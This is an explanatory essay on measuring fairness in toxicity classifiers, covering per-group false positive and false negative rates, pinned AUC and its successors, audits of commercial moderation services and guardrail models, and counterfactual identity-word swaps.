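Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point for a given share. For comments that mention the group, t is 0.84 and d′ is 2.12. Lowering the FPR to 5% requires raising t to 1.64, which makes the FNR Φ(1.64 − 2.12), or about 32%.

The higher threshold spares 108 harmless comments, but the classifier now misses about 89 toxic ones instead of 28. It now meets the author's reading of equality of opportunity but not the target's, because the TPRs are 68% and 90%. The precision figures are no longer close either, at 84% and 61%.

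The classifier is worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones when they mention the group. Its AUC is roughly 0.93 for these comments and 0.98 for the others, for which d′ is 2.93. To bring both error rates for comments that mention the group to the level of the rest, the site needs a better classifier.

### Whose group counts

The example groups comments by whom they mention, which is only one possibility. A loan application concerns one applicant, who belongs to some group, but a post has an author, an audience and often a subject. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022) point out in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* that each can have a different complaint. Authors have a claim to be heard, the people a post describes have a claim to fair representation, and readers have a claim to a fair share of good information. Neumann and colleagues write about misinformation,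 but these claims carry over quite easily to abuse. They also consider people who report posts. A site wrongs these people if it gives their reports too little credit, and members of a heavily abused group may have to do more of the reporting.

For abusive comments there are four candidates: the people a comment mentions, its author, its target and its readers. The first three come apart in cases like these:

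| Comment | Group mentioned | Author's group | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gay man writes "What a goal last night" | None | Gay | None |
| A straight man writes "I can't stand gay people" | Gay people | Straight | Gay people |
| A gay man writes "He shouted 'I hate gays' at me on the bus" | Gay people | Gay | The author, in the quoted words only |
| Someone writes that people with more melanin are worth less | None by name | Unknown | Black people |

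If a classifier wrongly flags the first comment, a test based on mentions counts the error in the background set, which raises the comparison group's FPR. Grouping comments by mention instead of by author can change the result a lot. Suppose gay users write 1,000 harmless comments and mention gay people in 100 of them, while other users write 1,000 harmless comments and mention gay people in 10. With the FPRs from the example (20% for comments that mention the group, 5% for the rest), the classifier flags 65 of the gay users' comments and about 52 of the other users'. Grouped by author, the FPRs are 6.5% and 5.2%, a ratio of about 1.3, compared with a ratio of four when grouped by mention. Both ratios are correct, but the one based on mentions measures how the classifier treats conversation about gay people, while the one based on authors measures how it treats gay users overall.

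The second comment is abuse, so missing it harms gay people, and correctly flagging it removes a straight man's comment. Straight people also write harmless comments about gay people, so a high FPR on comments that mention a group partly burdens people outside it. The example doesn't show how many of the 144 wrongly flagged authors belong to the group.

In the third comment, a victim quotes the abuse. Removing it silences someone whom the rule against abuse should protect. Existing services often make this type of mistake. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with over five million queries and found that they flag too much counter-speech, which challenges hate speech and often repeats its wording. They also flag too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. Whether a comment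 with such a slur is harmless depends partly on the author's group, so a test that ignores authors lacks a fact it needs to get the label right.

The fourth comment paraphrases a sentence that Hartmann and colleagues quote from a dataset of implicit hate speech. It is plainly racist but names no race, so if a classifier missed it, a test that searches for identity terms would not count the error among comments about Black people. All five services missed too much implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Human raters can assign a target even when a comment contains no identity term. For example, Gupta and colleagues show a hostile comment calling someone an "America hating jihadi", which raters marked as aimed at Middle Eastern people.

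Most tests group comments by what they mention, because researchers seldom know who wrote or read them. Dixon and colleagues give this reason for looking at content. Baldini, Wei and colleagues had the same problem in *Your fairness may vary* (2021). They compared comments that mention any religion with comments that mention none, then did the same for race and gender. Finer groups would have been small and overlapping. In one of their test sets, 40% of the comments about men were also about women.

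Companies know more about their users, but often not enough. According to Bakalar and colleagues, internet platforms may ask for age and gender but rarely collect or infer race, religion or sexual orientation, and the Facebook team had no data to analyse for some groups. Beutel and colleagues could group by author demographics only because a small number of users had volunteered the information, and there were too few of these users to study combinations of groups. Other researchers have used dialect as a stand-in for an author's race.

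Grouping by target normally means that raters infer the target from the text, as in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024), which compares FPRs and FNRs across the targets that raters identified. In practice this can be the same as grouping by mention. *Same Same, But Different* takes its targets from the identity labels in Civil Comments, a large public set of news comments. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) uses labels from the same collection but describes them as the identities that a comment mentions. The test in the paper on prompted language models is meant to show whether different groups of users receive equal treatment, but it measures FPRs on Civil Comments, grouped by mention. The 89% figure is for comments that mention Muslims, and it's uncertain how many of those comments Muslims wrote.

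Readers are the hardest group to test for, because a comment has one author and may have thousands of readers. The site would need to know who saw each toxic comment the classifier missed. Bakalar and colleagues sketch a scheme for spam with a separate cost for every pairing of a publisher's group with a reader's group, but they give no measurements.

### The case for sharing wrongful removals equally

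Even with perfect data on authors, one would need a reason to care about equal FPRs. The argument for the author's reading goes roughly like this:

1. Losing a comment is a burden, because it takes away a chance to be heard.
2. An author whose comment breaks no rule has done nothing to deserve that burden.
3. Every classifier makes mistakes, so a site that uses one accepts some wrongful removals as the price of less abuse for everybody.
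4. Nobody should pay more of a common price because of the group they belong to.

It follows that harmless comments from every group should face removal at the same rate.

The first premise is stronger for removal than for a warning or a short delay. The second premise depends on the labels, since a comment counts as harmless only because raters said so. The argument is also about the people who write comments, so it applies to a test based on mentions of a group only if members of that group write many of the comments about it or have a special interest in being able to discuss it. Both conditions seem plausible for a comment like "I am a gay man", but less so for comments about Christians on a site where most users are Christian.

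Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, in particular whether the FPR measures the harm to an individual. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that a group's FPR shouldn't be treated as an individual's risk of error. Suppose a site flags every comment with at least a 20% chance of being toxic. Two comments that each have a 25% chance get the same treatment, whatever they mention. One group can still have a higher FPR because a larger share of its harmless comments reach the 20% threshold. On this view, no commenter has been treated worse than another. Beutel and colleagues consider calibration important but say it doesn't reflect what users experience. Members of a group who keep losing harmless comments may stop posting, even if the site handled each comment consistently.

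Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook reject equal error rates for a related reason. They would decide how many wrongly flagged comments are as bad as one missed toxic comment, and call that number c. If a comment has probability q of being toxic, the expected harm is 1 − q from flagging it and c × q from leaving it up. The two are equal at q = 1/(1 + c), so the site should flag everything above that probability. If each kind of error is equally bad in every group, the cut-off should be the same for every group.

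In the example of the 2,000 comments, under the bell-curve assumption, a comment at the threshold has a 20% chance of being toxic if it mentions the group and a 13% chance if it doesn't. By Facebook's measure, the site is a little too lenient on comments that mention the group, although it wrongly flags them four times as often as other comments. After the repair that equalizes FPRs, the cut-offs would be 57% for comments that mention the group and 13% for the rest. To justify that gap, the site would have to treat a missed toxic comment as about one ninth as serious if it mentions the group. Bakalar and colleagues make this objection about groups of authors, where equal error rates mean more leniency towards the group that posts more bullying. The objection seems stronger when the groups are the people mentioned, because the leniency then exposes the group that already receives the most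 abuse.

They also object that easy comments distort error rates. Suppose 690 of the 920 harmless background comments are ones no classifier would flag, such as birthday wishes. All 46 mistakes then fall among the other 230, where the FPR is 20%, the same as for comments that mention the group. Abusers could exploit a similar weakness in equal FNRs. If abusers in one group flooded a site with obvious harassment, which the classifier catches easily, their group's FNR would fall, and a site committed to equal rates would have to let more of their subtler abuse through.

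Beutel and colleagues partly address this by comparing harmless content that raters found equally close to breaking the rules. In their product, one group of users had more content near the line, which explained some of the gap in FPRs but not all of it. I expect the same for many comment classifiers, but each one has to be measured. A gap that remains after this comparison is much better evidence of unfairness than the raw difference.

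Another objection is that the four premises, even if true, leave out the people whom abuse drives from discussions. Hartmann and colleagues note that users whom a platform fails to protect may lose trust in it and leave. If a site reduces wrongful removals of a group's comments by letting through more abuse of that group, it may silence more of the group's members than it helps.

The usual response is to require equalized odds, which compares both false positive and false negative rates across groups. Pruksachatkun and colleagues choose it for toxicity classification for this reason. Baldini and colleagues associate false negatives with people feeling threatened and false positives with censorship. They score a classifier by the larger of the gaps between groups in these two rates, so a small gap in one can't offset a large gap in the other.

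Both gaps can also hurt the same group. In a student report from Stanford, Reichert and colleagues state that their models' FPRs and FNRs were both two to three times as high on comments that mention an identity as on other comments. However, their figures seem inconsistent. For one model they give an FPR of at most 3% and an FNR of at most 8% on both sets of comments. At least 92% of toxic comments would then score above the threshold and at least 97% of harmless ones below it, so the AUC would have to be at least 0.89, but they report 0.76. They may have divided the errors by all comments in each set. If so, the model missed roughly 54% of the toxic comments that mention an identity and 44% of other toxic comments. That gap is much smaller than the one they report, but it is in the same direction as the gap in FPRs.

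Equalized odds does not determine how much abuse a site should tolerate to keep harmless comments up. A classifier can satisfy it by flagging 5% of harmless comments and missing 10% of toxic ones in every group, or by flagging 1% and missing 40% in every group. People's preference between the two would depend on whether they worry more about abuse or about losing their own comments, and many members of a frequently attacked group have reason to worry about both.

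## Error rates on comments that mention identity groups

Both readings of equality of opportunity require measuring error rates for each group. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw made an early attempt after harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores. They traced the problem to the training data, tried a simple fix, and wrote a set of test sentences that auditors were still using in 2024.

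### How "gay" came to raise the score

The team listed 51 identity terms and counted how often each one appeared in the Wikipedia comments that they used for training. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. To get from these figures to the share of comments with the word that were toxic, one also needs the base rate, which was 9.6% in a test set from the same collection. Bayes' rule then gives

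P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

About 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, six times the base rate. The share was about 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual" and 9% for "atheist". These are rough estimates because they are calculated from rounded published frequencies.

A program that learns to predict these labels is more accurate if it treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity, because more than half of the comments containing the word are labeled toxic. It could in principle use the surrounding words to recognize the harmless ones. But only about 640 of the 127,820 comments (0.5%) contain the word, and perhaps 270 of those were harmless. Dixon and colleagues think the model had too few examples to learn the difference.

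To correct the imbalance, they added harmless text containing the affected terms until the toxic share of texts containing each term matched that of the whole collection. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their model was sensitive to length. The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They checked this assumption by having 1,000 of the texts labelled, and 99.5% were non-toxic.

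The repair added 4,620 texts, equal to less than 4% of the original training set. Most of them probably contained the word "gay." About 370 of the 640 original comments with that word were toxic, and lowering that share to 9.6% would take about 3,200 more nontoxic comments containing it.

More training data can improve a model whatever the data contain, so the team also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen article texts. They trained each of the three models ten times, since training results vary by chance.

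### Testing with sentence templates

To test the models, Dixon and colleagues wrote templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "[identity] people are gross and universally terrible". Filling in the identity terms produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Each term appears in the same 1,500 or so sentences, so any difference in error rates between two terms must come from the terms themselves.

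For each model, they set the threshold at the score where the false positive rate (FPR) equals the false negative rate (FNR) on ordinary comments. They then added up how far each term's error rates were from the overall ones:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

Here t runs over the identity terms, FPRₜ is the false positive rate on sentences containing term t, and FPR is the rate on all template sentences. If both sums are zero, the model meets equalized odds across the terms. Equality of opportunity requires only the first sum to be zero under the author's reading, and only the second under the target's reading.

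| Model | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Random texts added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Balancing texts added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The random texts did not help, so the improvement came from training on harmless text that contained the identity terms. There was almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. The false negative difference also fell, even though training on many harmless uses of "gay" could have made the model miss abuse containing the word.

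The sums are too large to come from a single model, though. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a sum over about 50 terms cannot exceed 50. The published figures are presumably totals over the ten training runs. If so, the average term's FPR was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the repair and about 11 points after it, a reduction of less than a third.

A single sum also does not show how FPRs differ between terms, so finding out who is affected requires looking at the rate for each term. One term whose FPR is 50 points too high adds as much to the sum as fifty terms that are each off by one point, and an unusually low FPR counts the same as an unusually high one.

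### Pinned AUC and why its authors gave it up

The equality differences also depend on the threshold, and sites choose different thresholds or sort comments by score instead. Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, pinned AUC. For the word "gay", this is the AUC on a mixture of the test sentences containing the word and an equal number drawn at random from the whole test set. If sentences with "gay" score too high, the harmless ones will score higher than toxic sentences from the random half, and the AUC will drop.

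In the imaginary example with "tall", "average" and "short", the AUC within each set of comments is 0.93, even for "short", whose scores are inflated. The pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two. The lowest value is correctly the one for "short", but "tall" and "average" also look worse than they should, because half of each mixture is a random sample that contains comments with "short".

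The same team later published a critique of the measure. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, show that pinned AUC is an average of four separate AUCs, weighted by the number of pairs that each one compares. The weights therefore change with the share of toxic comments in each half of the mixture. Counting the pairs gives these weights for three cases:

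| Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | Both halves 50% toxic | "Gay" sentences 67% toxic, random half 50% | Comments on homosexuality 28% toxic, random half 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | Random half | 25% | 26% | 12% |
| Group | Group | 25% | 23% | 34% |
| Group | Random half | 25% | 34% | 44% |
| Random half | Group | 25% | 17% | 10% |

The last row is the one that reveals false positives, because it shows whether harmless comments about the group score higher than toxic comments in general. In the middle case, an experiment from the critique, researchers deleted half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the test set and tested the first version of Perspective again. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed, because the comparison on which it did badly now counted for less.

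The last column uses the base rates from Borkan and colleagues' collection of real comments. At those rates, the comparison that reveals false positives would make up only a tenth of the average, so a classifier could wrongly flag many comments about gay people and still have a good pinned AUC.

Researchers continued to use pinned AUC after the critique. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), suggests using it to rank groups, with the lowest value indicating the most bias. Hartmann and colleagues used it in *Lost in Moderation*, their audit of commercial services, but on test sets in which half of each group's comments were toxic, which keeps the four weights equal. Pinned AUC still mixes false positives with false negatives, so a low value does not show which kind of error affects a group.

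### Five measures that replaced it

In their other 2019 paper, Borkan and colleagues report the comparisons separately. They call the comments that mention a group the subgroup and the remaining comments the background, and they compute three AUCs:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup. A low value means that the classifier is bad at telling them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. A low value points to false positives in the subgroup.
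- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value points to false negatives in the subgroup.

Two further metrics are the average equality gaps for harmless and for toxic comments. Each gap is the probability that a subgroup comment scores higher than a background comment with the same label, minus one half, so it is positive when the subgroup's comments tend to score higher. The gap for harmless comments corresponds to equality of opportunity from the perspective of a comment's author, and the gap for toxic comments corresponds to it from the perspective of a comment's target.

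A small invented example shows what each measure catches. Suppose that the background consists of two harmless comments scoring 0.2 and 0.3 and two toxic ones scoring 0.7 and 0.8. The subgroup also has two comments of each kind, and five different classifiers score them as follows:

| Subgroup's scores | Harmless | Toxic | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Gap, harmless | Gap, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
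| Slightly too high | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.85, 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Much too high | 0.6, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.95 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Much too low | 0.05, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Poorly separated | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.65 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Too spread out | 0.1, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the subgroup's scores are slightly too high, every AUC is perfect because a threshold of 0.6 still separates all the toxic comments from all the harmless ones. But a cautious site with a threshold of 0.35 would flag both harmless comments about the group and no other harmless comments. Only the gaps reveal this bias. However, the gaps are the same when the scores are much too high, because they depend only on which comment scores higher and not on how much higher. The BPSN AUC is needed to show that a harmless comment about the group now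 scores higher than a toxic one.

None of the five measures detects the problem in the last row, a case that Borkan and colleagues themselves list as a blind spot. At a threshold of 0.6, this classifier catches both toxic comments in the background but only one of the two in the subgroup, so the true positive rates (TPRs) are 100% and 50%. This is a clear failure of equality of opportunity on the target's reading. A gap of zero guarantees only that equality of opportunity holds at some threshold, such as 0.75 here, where the classifier catches half of the toxic comments in each set. That does not help the people a site is meant to protect if the site uses a threshold of 0.6.

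A similar problem has turned up with real comments. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compares an ordinarily trained classifier with two versions trained in ways meant to make them fairer. Both changes raised the BPSN AUC by similar amounts. The ordinary classifier never scored a harmless comment that mentioned an identity above 0.99, but the other two did so for 1.5% to 4.3% of such comments. A site that automatically removed only comments scoring above 0.99 would therefore have started removing harmless comments that mentioned an identity after switching to either version, despite the higher BPSN AUC.

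### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used the five measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had built with the data balancing described above. These are some of the results on the template sentences:

| Word | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Gap for harmless, version 1 | Gap for harmless, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
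| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 is worse than guessing, because it means that in version 1 a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence without the word 57% of the time. In version 6 this happened 9% of the time. The subgroup AUC for all of these words was at least 0.98 in both versions, so Perspective almost always ranked hostile sentences about gay people above friendly ones, but it scored both kinds too high.

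The gaps narrowed much less, and for "bisexual" and "black" they widened. In version 6, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than other harmless sentences 97% of the time, compared with 98% before. Whether Perspective came closer to equality of opportunity on the author's reading therefore depends on the threshold. A site that flags only very high scores probably made far fewer mistakes with version 6, but one with a low threshold may have treated harmless sentences about gay people almost as unequally as before.

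Template sentences are short and blunt, so the team also collected about 1.8 million real comments from online forums. Crowd workers labelled every comment for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, marked which identities the comment referred to. The workers could recognise references that contain no identity term, such as "same-sex marriage". Some comments were sent to the workers because an earlier model had predicted that they mentioned an identity, so unusual references are probably underrepresented.

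Both versions of Perspective did worse on the real comments than on the templates, and their results varied more between groups. The bias towards high scores was strongest for comments mentioning Black, gay or Jewish people and weakest for those mentioning men, Christians or Asian people. Harmless comments about most groups scored higher than other harmless comments, while toxic comments about them tended to score lower than other toxic comments. A threshold may therefore flag more of the harmless comments about a group and also miss more of the toxic ones.

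The repair worked mainly on comments of fewer than 100 characters. In version 1, the scores of toxic and harmless short comments about homosexuality overlapped almost completely, but by version 6 the scores of the harmless ones had fallen. Results improved for most other groups too, but not for comments mentioning Black or Asian people, groups about which Jigsaw had added no harmless text. Borkan and colleagues found little change across comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added mostly short text, because the imbalance was worst among short comments, so the classifier improved almost only where it got new data. This supports Dixon and colleagues' explanation of the bias and suggests that data balancing has to cover each group and each kind of comment separately.

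### Audits that measure error rates

More recent audits cover other services and newer models, but not all of them measure error rates, which requires labeled text. Without labels, an audit can only show how often a system flags text about each group, which is what demographic parity compares. Because toxic comments make up a larger share of the text about some groups than others, unequal flagging rates alone are not evidence of errors.

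The audit in *Lost in Moderation* measures error rates. Hartmann and colleagues sent text from four labelled datasets to five commercial services between March and August 2024. One dataset was Civil Comments, the collection of news comments, and another was ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written sentences that insult groups without slurs or swearing. Half of the texts in each test were toxic. The overall results on these two were:

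| Service | FPR, Civil Comments | FNR, Civil Comments | FPR, ToxiGen | FNR, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's reported false negative rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen looks wrong. On a test set that is half toxic, the reported accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply a false negative rate of about 54%.

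A single error rate is not enough to judge a service. In the table, Perspective missed about a fifth of the toxic news comments but three quarters of the toxic ToxiGen sentences. Its AUC on ToxiGen was still 0.83, so it ranked the sentences fairly well but scored most of the toxic ones below the threshold. For the overall tests on these two datasets, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts on which all raters agreed, so the services would probably make more mistakes on the disputed comments that real sites receive.

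On Civil Comments, Perspective's pinned AUC was 0.86 for comments about LGBTQIA+ people and 0.87 for comments about Black people, compared with 0.94 for comments about women and 0.95 for comments about disabled people. The services tended to flag too many harmless texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Most missed a lot of the abuse aimed at disabled people, and Microsoft's service in particular missed abuse aimed at Asian and Latinx people.

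Google's classifier had the most extreme result, with a false positive rate on ToxiGen as high as 99% for some groups. It did worst on texts about Jewish people and disabled people. It flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

This may partly be an artefact of the audit. Google's service also scores text for topics, including "Health" and "Religion & belief", and Hartmann and colleagues took the highest score among the categories that they thought fitted each dataset. If those included the topic categories, a high score may have meant only that a sentence was about religion or disability, not that it was hateful. That would also explain why replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" did not reveal the large bias against Muslims that the auditors expected, since both words are about religion.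 A site that removed everything with a high score in any category would still delete these sentences, but it could fix the problem by ignoring some categories rather than retraining the model.

Two members of the team also read a sample of 928 false positives, using estimates of how much each word had raised the score. Neutral sentences in which only the identity term had raised the score made up 27% of the sample for Microsoft, 20% for Amazon, 18% for Google, 15% for OpenAI and 6% for Perspective. The problem that Dixon and colleagues described was therefore still common in 2024, though less so in Perspective, which their company had tried to repair.

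Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, also measure error rates, but only on harmless text. They tested Perspective, OpenAI's and Google's moderation services, an Anthropic model and the guardrail model Llama Guard on seven datasets, including descriptions of films and television shows. Their measure is

Speech suppression = FPR on text about a group / FPR on the whole dataset

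A service that wrongly flags 6% of harmless text about disability and 3% of harmless text overall would have a ratio of 2. The ratio does not count missed abuse, so it can test equality of opportunity only for people who write harmless text.

Seven of the nine groups had values above 1, with some variation between services. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. Text about men and white people was also more likely than average to be wrongly flagged, so the problem may partly be that these systems react to talk about identity in general. However, the services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm or a health matter, text about sexual orientation as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent.

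The best evidence on abuse that current language models miss comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026). In September 2026, Wang and Song prompted four models from Chinese companies to classify the sentences in HateCheck, a public test of hate speech detectors. They focused on 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, that exist in identical form for seven groups. For each template, they compared the error for one group with the average error for the other six.

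All four models had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the true negative rate) of at least 95%. But Hy4 Preview's FNR was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful sentences about women than for the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher, so both clearly fail the target's reading of equality of opportunity. Hy4 Preview missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or about 10%, which puts its FNR for the other groups at roughly 1.5%. The gap was 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and too small to distinguish from chance for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

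The models also had to give a reason for each decision. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike of one individual, but it classed the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. Its reasons differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song compared. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision, but the pattern is consistent with the errors.

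Telling the models that hate speech includes abuse based on sex did not reliably help. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. Its gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition did not list immigration status and the model applied it literally. A site that writes its own rules for a prompted model should probably retest each group after every change to the wording.

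GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. In the templates shared by all groups, the excess shrank to 3.6 points. Wang and Song conclude that the false positive gaps come mostly from the composition of the test. That is a reasonable claim about the effect of the identity word, but it rests on only 96 harmless templates, and the uncertainty for GLM runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Even if the claim is right, a person whose harmless comment is removed because it contains a reclaimed slur is still affected by the error.

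### Audits that measure only scores or flagging rates

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compares the scores that seven systems, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and several large language models, gave to more than 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups. The systems gave the same sentence markedly different scores, especially for some groups. At least some of the systems must therefore treat these groups badly at any shared threshold, but comparing scores does not show which ones.

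Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, measure flagging rates. They examined three guardrail models and four filters that developers use to remove harmful text before training a language model. Two of the filters are word lists, and the other two are classifiers. The text came from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. These are some of the shares that each system flagged:

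| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| Shutterstock list of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |

The differences are large, and Stranisci and colleagues describe them as the erasure of marginalised groups. If a filter removes text about transgender people before training and a guardrail then blocks such text in the model's answers, the second loss adds to the first. But the table does not show how many of the flagged sentences were harmless.

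The rates are even harder to interpret because the comparison uses only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Many were included because they contained a word from the Shutterstock list, which was true of far more sentences about transgender people than about cisgender people. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agree moderately well with that list, so they may have flagged more sentences about transgender people because more of these sentences were sexually explicit, not because of the word "transgender".

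In the audit, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2% of those that mention people from other regions. But 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans contained a word from the sexual list, so the result is little evidence of how the model would treat sentences about Central Americans without such words.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from training data. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. This comes closer to measuring errors, and it suggests that the systems remove far too much when used to filter training data. But it estimates precision rather than the FPR, and Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. They also do not break the students'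 decisions down by group. To test equality of opportunity on the author's reading, they would need labels for harmless sentences about each group, including those that no filter flagged.

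## Swapping the identity word in a sentence

Changing only the identity word in a sentence and scoring it again shows whether that word itself raises the score, which group error rates don't show. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tried this with a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

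### Counterfactual token fairness

Researchers call the swapped sentence a counterfactual, because it is what the author might have written about another group. Garg and colleagues' criterion, counterfactual token fairness, requires the two versions to get nearly the same score. Write f(x) for the score of sentence x and Φ(x) for all the sentences made from x by exchanging one identity term for another. The criterion is

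|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, for every x′ in Φ(x)

where ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. Dixon and colleagues' templates also put many identity terms into one sentence, but they compared error rates, which requires a label for every sentence. Here the tester only has to decide that both versions deserve the same score.

In an invented example, "My neighbour is Muslim" scores 0.62 and "My neighbour is Christian" scores 0.11. The difference is 0.51, so the classifier fails if ε is 0.1. Garg and colleagues summarise many swaps by averaging the absolute differences. If "My neighbour is Jewish" scores 0.33, the gap for the original sentence is (0.51 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.40. Because the differences are absolute, the gap doesn't show which group gets the higher scores. It also doesn't determine which sentences a site flags. A site with a threshold of 0.8 would flag none of the three, while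 one with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the first.

On short comments from an internet forum, the ordinary classifier had an average gap of 0.14 for harmless comments and 0.24 for toxic ones. Some of the gap for toxic comments may be justified.

### When a swap changes the meaning

"That's so gay" uses "gay" as an insult, and replacing the word with "straight" removes the insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Stereotypes also produce them. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) give the example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. The post is still hate speech if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but it makes little sense with "women". A classifier required to give all three versions the same score would score the one about women too high or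 the other two too low.

Garg and colleagues addressed this problem by concentrating on harmless comments, because an insult that works against only one group will usually be in a comment that raters called toxic. This approach misses some cases, since a harmless comment about "black power" can become racist when "white" replaces "black".

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead use GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate the probability of each version of a sentence, and they keep only the swaps that are at least as probable as the original. Members of the research team tested the method by judging posts from the social network Gab. In 500 posts where GPT-2 gave the original term the highest probability, the judges picked that term out of four options 75% of the time. When they had to choose the better of two swaps, their choice matched GPT-2's ranking only 63% of the time, compared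 with 50% expected by chance.

They then trained classifiers with a penalty for scoring a post and its swapped version differently. When the penalty applied to all swaps of non-hateful Gab posts, the F1 score (a combination of precision and the TPR) fell from 73.3 to 70.0. When it applied only to plausible swaps, F1 stayed at 73.3, and the swap gap on template sentences fell by more than half. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, F1 rose from 78.5 to 82.0.

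However, the filter relies on GPT-2's stereotypes. GPT-2 may assign a lower probability to "Muslims condemned the terrorist attack" when any other group is swapped in. The filter would then drop those swaps from training and leave a high toxicity score for this harmless sentence uncorrected.

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, produced sentence pairs with word lists, a rewriting program and the language model GPT-3. They asked crowd workers whether both versions in each pair deserved the same treatment, and the workers said yes for more than 75% of the pairs. The researchers also trained a model to predict these judgements, so that the workers didn't have to read every pair.

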